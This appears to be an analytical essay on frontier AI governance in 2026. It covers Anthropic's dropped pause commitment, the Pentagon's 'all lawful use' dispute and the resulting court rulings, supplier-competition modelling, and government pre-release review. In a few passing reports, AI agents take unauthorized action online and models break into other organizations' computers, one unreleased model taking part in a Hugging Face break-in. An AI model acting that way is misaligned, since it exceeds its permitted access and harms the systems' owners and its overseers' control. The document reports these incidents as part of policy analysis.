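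Later events partly support him. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies had temporarily stopped some training after AI agents took unauthorized action on the internet. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases that November. So developers sometimes stop without a binding promise, but they choose when to stop, what to stop and for how long. An absolute commitment is supposed to work even when they would rather not stop.

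### A pause as a warning

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other companies. Karnofsky thinks this failed because there is a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results fell in this gap. He thinks that if Anthropic had paused all development on such evidence, it would have looked deluded, and people would have taken a later, better-founded warning less seriously.

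GovAI disagrees about the likely effect. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously, because it would have been expensive. It might have prompted other companies and governments to act together. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk but still justifies a release won't get the same reaction.

No frontier developer has tested either prediction by stopping all its work for a long period. But unclear evidence is also a problem for the new policy. If Anthropic can seldom prove that a model is dangerous, a policy that relies on its overall judgment may never lead it to stop. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparency but feared that danger would rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. A fixed threshold can provide such a moment even if nobody can prove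 it is in exactly the right place.

### What the promises did inside the company

Karnofsky's most distinctive argument is about how rigid promises affect the people who have to keep them. He thinks they worked well for the biology filters. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff handled customer complaints, decided on exemptions and worked with partner companies. Many of these people had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its filters so robust without something like the policy, although he isn't sure the result justified all the effort.

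The effect on security was mixed. The company worked hard to limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal the very large files that contain a model's weights. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable bet but worries it drew attention away from many small, ordinary improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

The promises stopped being useful at the next level of safeguards, which called for protection against state-backed attackers. This was so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the threshold was still distant. Karnofsky concludes that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

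He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the next thresholds or that safeguards were on track. A different conclusion could have forced Anthropic to stop development alone. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account of the pressure is credible because admitting to it doesn't help his employer.

However, the pressure arises because the company that judges the model also bears the consequences of an unfavorable verdict. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let someone else judge the model. Karnofsky responds that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. The new policy doesn't remove the pressure, because Anthropic takes on extra duties if it calls a model highly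 capable.

### What Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea supports his account, because it included an escape clause in case careful developers slowed down while others rushed ahead.

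Under that clause, a developer could continue if the risk from others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also keep testing its models and working on safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy had only the exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic added a clause closer to METR's in 2024, and in version 2.2 the clause is in a footnote to the paragraph on how the policy could change. The original idea allowed for an exit, as Karnofsky says, but someone who read Anthropic's policy in 2023 had good reason to think the company would pause even if its competitors didn't.

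Some employees encouraged this view. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the company against state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz, who collected these exchanges, concludes that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on.

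Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Thomas thinks critics take Hubinger's comment out of context, but he agrees with their broader point that the early policy and many employees, himself included, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He thinks this showed poor judgment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, though he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it.

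The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused the company of benefiting from that impression. He argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but rejected the last charge, saying the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law.

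Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argues that a company should still answer for a promise it was right to break. Otherwise it can make promises that are too strong, benefit from them, and withdraw them without consequence when they become hard to keep.

### Promises that the maker can rewrite

If a company can change a promise whenever it likes, the promise may fail when people need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, can recall almost no case in which an AI company kept a promise to do something expensive for safety when the time came. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market's estimate was near zero, according to Mowshowitz.

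Karnofsky disputes the claim that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time. He began to push for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He also thinks embarrassment is a strong incentive, because employees know that leaders will be annoyed and performance reviews will suffer if the company misses a goal it has announced.

Both are partly right. A company will usually keep a promise if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards, so the threat of embarrassment was enough to make it keep that promise. A pause of several years could have destroyed the business, and no embarrassment would have outweighed that. Anthropic removed the promise to pause before it had to keep it, which Mowshowitz considers more honest than quietly breaking it later.

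GovAI reached a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own reasoning it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, but this would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks, which GovAI thought was the best option. GovAI was less troubled by the loss of the promise than other critics, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

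GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also have made smaller promises, such as committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its Roadmap goals, or requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These commitments would be absolute, but small enough that the company could be expected to keep them. They would lack the old promise's main attraction, which was a guarantee of an acceptable level of risk.

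The loss of trust also affects relative commitments. Kaplan said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing on catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that the company should stop using the word "committed" for plans it may change. A promise to match competitors works only if they believe it, and they have now seen Anthropic withdraw an earlier promise.

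### The effect on other developers

Critics asked Karnofsky whether Anthropic was inviting a race to the bottom by being the first to abandon its ambition openly. He answered that promises to pause unilaterally weren't doing much good, since a company that cared little about safety would abandon one anyway once it became a burden, so it was better to drop them early. He thought it would be worse to wait and then use the escape clause, because other developers would learn that they could scrap their commitments when they became inconvenient and nobody would react.

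He hopes that companies will instead compete over what they actually do. If Anthropic publishes good Risk Reports and Roadmaps, outsiders can compare them with those of other companies and press for improvement. He concedes that the policy can't force a company to make these documents good, and that the pressure depends on how much people worry about AI.

GovAI worries that companies which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy only part of the change, and could cite it as an excuse to weaken their promises without also publishing more about their risks. Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, because a company known for caution has now endorsed the argument for racing.

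The industry also lost an example. As long as one leading developer promised to show that its risks were acceptable before going ahead, critics could ask the others why they didn't do the same. Without such a company, going ahead without that proof can come to look normal. A promise to match the industry's best practice would then require less, even if no other company had changed anything. Karnofsky replies that no company was going to do what the old promise described, so the example was partly an illusion. That is a fair criticism of the promise to pause for years, but Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard, and the promise had helped it do so.

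### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic published the new policy in the same week that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company loosen its restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Fortune (2026) covered the two events in the same article, and Engadget linked them in its headline, but CP24 reported that any connection was unclear. CP24's report dates the ultimatum to the day of the announcement in one passage and to the day before in another.

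The timing is the main evidence that the dispute and the changes were linked. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the changes only "very recently," so the dispute could have affected the final decision or its date. Anthropic denied any connection, but it had an obvious reason to do so. In an interview carried in SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, attributed the change to the company's confidence in its product rather than to military pressure, though he was an outside observer.

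The history of the policy is better evidence against a link, because the drafting began too early to have been a response to an ultimatum that week. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. Thomas separately recalls that staff were discussing something similar as early as January 2025, and that many of them had been able to see near-final drafts for at least three months. In its archive of Roadmap goals, Anthropic dates the original version of its goal on testing the filters to February 19, five days before the announcement.

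The new policy also didn't give the Pentagon what it wanted. Hegseth's demand concerned restrictions on military use of Anthropic's models, while the policy covers catastrophic risks from developing and releasing them. According to CP24's source, Anthropic was still unwilling to give up its restrictions on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Pressure from the Pentagon is therefore unlikely to have caused the revision directly, although it might have influenced the exact date. The government's general attitude to regulation played a part, since Anthropic listed it among its reasons. The company had hoped that governments would eventually require similar safeguards from every developer, but no longer expected this to happen soon. Karnofsky gave this less weight. He had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and he described the revision mainly as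 a way to correct flaws in the policy's design.

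## How the most compliant supplier weakens the others

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's limits on what the military could do with its model, Claude. The most compliant supplier, the one that accepts the most of what a customer or government demands, puts pressure on limits like these. That supplier isn't necessarily the least careful developer. A company could have the industry's best filters against biological weapons and still let an army use its models for anything legal, while another could test its models badly but refuse all military work. But compliance can also mean less care when a customer asks for weaker safeguards as well as looser terms. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all lifted their ordinary safeguards when they supplied models for the military's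 unclassified systems.

### What a quality lead is worth

At equal prices, a supplier can keep a restriction on the use of its model only while the model's quality lead over the best unrestricted alternative exceeds the value the buyer loses to the restriction. Suppose a buyer values the model at 100 without the restriction and 90 with it. If the best unrestricted alternative is worth 80, the supplier's lead is 20 and the buyer accepts the restriction. If the alternative is worth 95, the lead is only 5, and the supplier loses the contract unless it cuts its price by more than 5, which amounts to paying the buyer to accept the restriction.

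If every supplier insists on the restriction, the buyer can't avoid it by switching, so the restriction stands, however small the leader's advantage.

With three suppliers, it matters which of them gives in. Suppose their models are worth 100, 95 and 80 without the restriction.

| Who accepts unrestricted use | A's offer | B's offer | C's offer | The buyer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 85 | 70 | A, with the restriction |
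| C | 90 | 85 | 80 | A, with the restriction |
| B and C | 90 | 95 | 80 | B, without it |
| A, B and C | 100 | 95 | 80 | A, without it |

C accepts first, but its model is too weak to take the contract. A loses the contract only when B accepts as well. If A then gives in too, it gets the contract back, B is no better off than at the start, and the only change is that the buyer has got rid of the restriction. B is tempted in much the same way as the developer that goes fast while its rival is careful.

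A supplier can also have an advantage because the buyer already uses its model. If switching to another model would cost the buyer 8, a lead of 5 protects a restriction as well as a lead of 13 would if switching were free. This protection is temporary, because the buyer can prepare a replacement while still using the old model.

A government can penalize a supplier that refuses its terms, as well as buy elsewhere. Suppose the contract is worth 3 to the supplier, which would give up as much as 8 to keep its restriction. The supplier would rather lose the contract than drop the restriction. But if the government can also impose a loss of 20, the supplier would lose 23 by refusing, so it gives in, even if it has a large lead and no competitor has accepted the government's terms.

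A government's threat to exclude a supplier works better when the government has good alternatives. If only C offers unrestricted use, the government loses 10 by excluding A, because it swaps an offer worth 90 for one worth 80. If B also offers unrestricted use, the government gains 5 by excluding A, so A has more reason to believe the threat.

### The demand for "all lawful use"

The fullest public account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin that sets out the facts neither side contests. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

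American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. With those exclusions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it gave the company the agreement worth up to $200 million that Hegseth later threatened to end.

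The exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all the department's contracts for AI services.

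Anthropic had a different reason for each exclusion. On surveillance, it thought existing law hadn't been written for what AI makes possible. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* quotes an example Amodei later gave: the government can legally buy commercial data about Americans, and AI now makes it useful to analyze that data in bulk. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei has said repeatedly that he doesn't oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle.

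The Pentagon's complaint was partly practical. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Tension grew after the military used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed an Anthropic executive had raised concerns afterwards, and Axios reported that the company denied it.

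### Acceptance, refusal and punishment

During this dispute, the Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI about classified work. A senior official told Axios that one of the three had already accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, and another source identified the company as xAI. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, updated on February 25, noted reports that xAI had signed an agreement that week to supply its model Grok for classified use without restrictions.

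Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. The government hasn't disputed this account.

If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates and all other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

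On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

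The formal designation followed on March 3. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He described Claude as a black box under the control of "a hostile party" and complained about Anthropic's terms and its statements to the press. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close."

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes," but OpenAI said it had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. As stated, these limits cover more than Anthropic had asked for.

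The Decoder quotes a contract term that bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. If the directive doesn't require human control in a given case, neither does this term. Unless the contract fixes the policy as of signing, the Pentagon could also loosen the limit by rewriting its directive.

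OpenAI also relies on technical measures. It supplies its models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The Decoder objects that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a server without human involvement. The objection is fair, but OpenAI could more easily cut off a weapon that depends on a data link than one that carries its own copy of the model.

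Two OpenAI employees defended the deal. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works there part-time, wrote that the company meant its red lines and wasn't looking for loopholes, but admitted that "the devil is in the details." Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, argued that anyone who doesn't trust the government to interpret laws and contracts honestly has no reason to think Anthropic's contractual limits would have held either.

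Mulligan is right about enforcement, because a company that can't see how the military uses its model has to trust the military, whatever the contract contains. But the two kinds of term give the company different grounds for complaint. If the Pentagon had used Claude to analyze purchased data about millions of Americans, it would arguably have broken its contract with Anthropic, even if the analysis was legal. Under a contract that allows all lawful purposes, the company first has to show that the use was illegal or crossed a more specific limit in the text.

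OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. He didn't know exactly what Anthropic had been offered, but thought it should have accepted if the terms were the same. The Pentagon may have treated the companies differently because OpenAI first agreed to the general principle and then negotiated limits within it, whereas Anthropic wanted exceptions to it.

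### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The law before Judge Lin defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, which Congress passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do something similar to an agency's information technology. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under that law.

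Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before acting, and had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The government had also narrowed its security argument during the case. Michael had at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. By the summer, the Pentagon was arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

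The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military procurement during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the exclusion. The unpredictability argument would apply equally to OpenAI or xAI.

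Those two judges upheld the exclusion on September 25, and the third dissented. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) points out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The opinion also cites the dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

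Judge Lin had read similar evidence more favorably to Anthropic. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem after learning of it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. In Judge Lin's view, it punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. If so, a competitor could expect to refuse a term safely by doing so quietly. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that this was legal. On that view, a supplier risks exclusion even if it refuses quietly.

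On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed pro-executive rulings (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

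Going into December, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Judge Lin ruled against the wider bans, which covered the whole federal government and contractors' business with Anthropic unrelated to Pentagon work. She also made clear that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Even a complete victory in court would protect Anthropic only from punishment and wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy a model with restrictions.

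The Pentagon has used that freedom. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the department had nearly finished moving these workloads and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

### Who should set the limits

The government's basic argument is democratic. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the law, and the military answers to both, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier may forbid uses that the law allows, a private company has some control over national defense, and a different company could use that control for worse purposes. Officials also told Axios that arguing with a supplier about individual uses, before or after the fact, was unworkable.

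Thayer (2026) made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier that takes on critical work while reserving control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be sure what it has bought.

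This is a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a defense contractor from using Claude for payroll.

Treating the law as the only limit also has problems. The law changes slowly, and Amodei's example of purchased data shows how a new capability can make a long-permitted practice far more intrusive. Just Security adds that what counts as lawful can depend on classified interpretations that neither the public nor the supplier can see. But the same secrecy would have made it hard for Anthropic to check its own exclusions, so a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for clear law.

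### Parity or threat

The Pentagon's demand didn't originate with xAI. Officials put it to Anthropic in the fall and Hegseth made it general policy in January, before xAI's acceptance became public in February. There is also no direct evidence that xAI's acceptance changed what OpenAI signed. If the Pentagon had considered Grok a full replacement for Claude, it would have had little reason to negotiate with OpenAI over red lines and technical safeguards. OpenAI evidently got more than xAI had asked for.

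xAI's acceptance was still useful to the Pentagon. It gave officials an example to mention to reporters, and made it true that at least one other vendor would accept the Pentagon's terms. In the three-supplier example, xAI resembles C, whose model is too weak to take the contract by itself. OpenAI resembles B. The Decoder argues that a joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have left the Pentagon much less room, even with xAI outside it. The example supports this, as long as the government doesn't punish all three.

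The theory explains less well why the Pentagon broke with Anthropic when it did. In February, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. The two exclusions had apparently hindered the Pentagon little in practice, since it had worked under them for about two years and, outside the negotiations over them, had given only positive feedback on Claude. Under the theory, Anthropic's large lead and the small burden of the exclusions should have kept them in place.

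The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon was thinking about more than one contract. Axios reported an acknowledgment that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. Suppose a restriction makes each supplier worth 10 less to the buyer, and conceding to one supplier would lead all four to demand the same. The buyer would then lose 40 by conceding, which is more than the 20 it would gain from that supplier's better model. The buyer may therefore accept a worse model for a few months to avoid setting a precedent.

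Anthropic did not give in to the threat, though it estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the contract. It may have expected the courts to block the worst of the measures, as Judge Lin did within a month. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, apparently before anyone mentioned a designation, so ordinary bargaining removed more of its limits than the threat did.

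The threat's influence on other suppliers is harder to judge. xAI was reportedly willing to comply before Hegseth carried out the threat. OpenAI was already negotiating, and a large contract that a rival has just lost is attractive even without a threat. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic when it refused, and every supplier that negotiates with the Pentagon from now on will know it too. Trade associations of government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Parity among suppliers probably explains why the Pentagon could do without Anthropic in the long run, while the punishment probably has more effect on what companies will dare to ask for in future negotiations.

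### What pulled the other way

Some employees took Anthropic's side against their own companies' commercial interests. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professionals from debating the risks of AI. Employers have reason to listen, because skilled staff can leave. In 2018, Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after a damaging internal fight. The possibility of another revolt didn't stop OpenAI from signing, but it may help explain why the company published its terms and answered questions about them in public.

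Consumers can easily switch chatbots to make a point, and in the days after OpenAI's deal, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Business customers were more worried about the government, because the contractors among them could lose their main customer. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

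A better model gave agencies their strongest reason to work with Anthropic. On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual abilities in cybersecurity, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. Judge Lin's temporary order allowed agencies to use the model but didn't require them to.

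## Other ways governments move the baseline

The Pentagon had power over Anthropic partly because it was a customer. A government can also change what AI developers do without buying anything from them. Since January 2025, the US government has withdrawn earlier safety rules, delayed the release of new models and brought companies together to sign a joint promise. Such measures affect a developer with a relative commitment both directly and through their effects on its competitors.

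### Withdrawing support

President Biden followed the voluntary commitments of July 2023 with an executive order that October. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they protected its weights and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

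The voluntary commitments still applied on their own terms because no regulation had replaced them, but the administration that had obtained them had left office, and the new one had other priorities. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes the plan the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan favored removing regulations and promoting free speech in AI systems, but it also supported model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity measures. The government was still interested in dangerous capabilities but was less willing to impose requirements on AI developers.

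It is hard to show that any company dropped a safeguard because of the rescission. METR still counted twelve published safety frameworks at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses about competitors within three months of Trump's return to office, but Anthropic had adopted its broad clause in October 2024, while Biden was president.

The clearest effect came a year later, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and cited the political shift against regulation as one reason.

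### Controlling release

By the summer of 2026 the same administration was intervening in the release of individual models. It issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," on June 1, going by the chronology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models this covered, using tests that the government could keep classified.

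Early critics disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it provided the basis for a workable system but failed to make that system mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Both had a point, because officials can have other ways to penalize refusal even when a scheme is voluntary on paper.

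Within two weeks, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

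Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't easily separate its foreign users from its American ones, which may be why an export rule could take a product off the market.

Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal was shorter than a full 30-day review would have been. But withdrawing a model lets down customers who already rely on it, and the company doesn't know how long the withdrawal will last. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor would have good reason to hand over its next model early, whether or not the law required it.

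The industry had not expected this. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by late June, companies that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach were reeling, and some in the industry wished for regulation like Biden's again. Biden's order had at least stated publicly what size of model it covered.

On August 4 the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. The government did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reconstructed its contents from press reports and a source familiar with the briefing. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a source told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined.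 Various administration officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review.

Common practice on release therefore became stricter in about two months, without a new statute. Before June, a leading American developer could release a model when it judged it ready, but by August the main developers had agreed to let the government examine their models before release.

### Later release and stronger safeguards

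A stricter rule on release doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Under the framework, companies reportedly submit a model as close to launch as possible. Thirty days may be long enough to find and close a gap in a filter, but probably not to retrain a model whose behavior is dangerous. No public document states what level of protection a model must have to pass. If a model waits a month and then goes on sale with the same filter, the rule has delayed the risk to the public by a month without reducing it.

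The delay can still be useful. Selected "trusted partners" get access to the most powerful models before everyone else, and if a model is good at finding software flaws, they could use the time to repair their own systems. This protects the partners without changing the model's safeguards. It also gives them a commercial advantage over other companies, and the list of partners is secret.

One reported provision might strengthen safeguards directly. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of it. Many proposals for regulation overlook that companies often use new models internally before selling them. This is a real problem, since an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

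Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. The best of them were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. If a closed developer waits 30 days and an open one doesn't, the closed developer loses about a quarter of that lead. Officials worry most about Chinese open models, which the review wouldn't cover. Some developers of open models still fear that the exclusion will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that the government has approved.

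Secrecy causes a separate problem for relative commitments. If a company has promised to follow industry practice but wasn't at the briefing, it can't find out what the practice is, and outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, made a similar complaint: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, also disliked the arrangement and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. In October, Conner found that it was still an open question even which models the framework covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

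### The White House accord

On September 29 the government tried persuasion. Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to the White House after several months in which their models had broken into other organizations' computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases at Anthropic and others at OpenAI and Meta. At the end of the meeting, the executives signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which the government also calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

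Trump signed it, as did five chief executives: Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Of the six companies known to have clauses about competitors in their safety frameworks, all but Microsoft and Amazon signed.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits." It will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and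 an independent committee of the board will receive all the reports. The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards.

The original text had no dates. On December 3, the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the six companies, as The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reported. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, appears in its place.)

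| Layer | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by December 31, minimum internal standards by January 31 | Each company's standards are its own |
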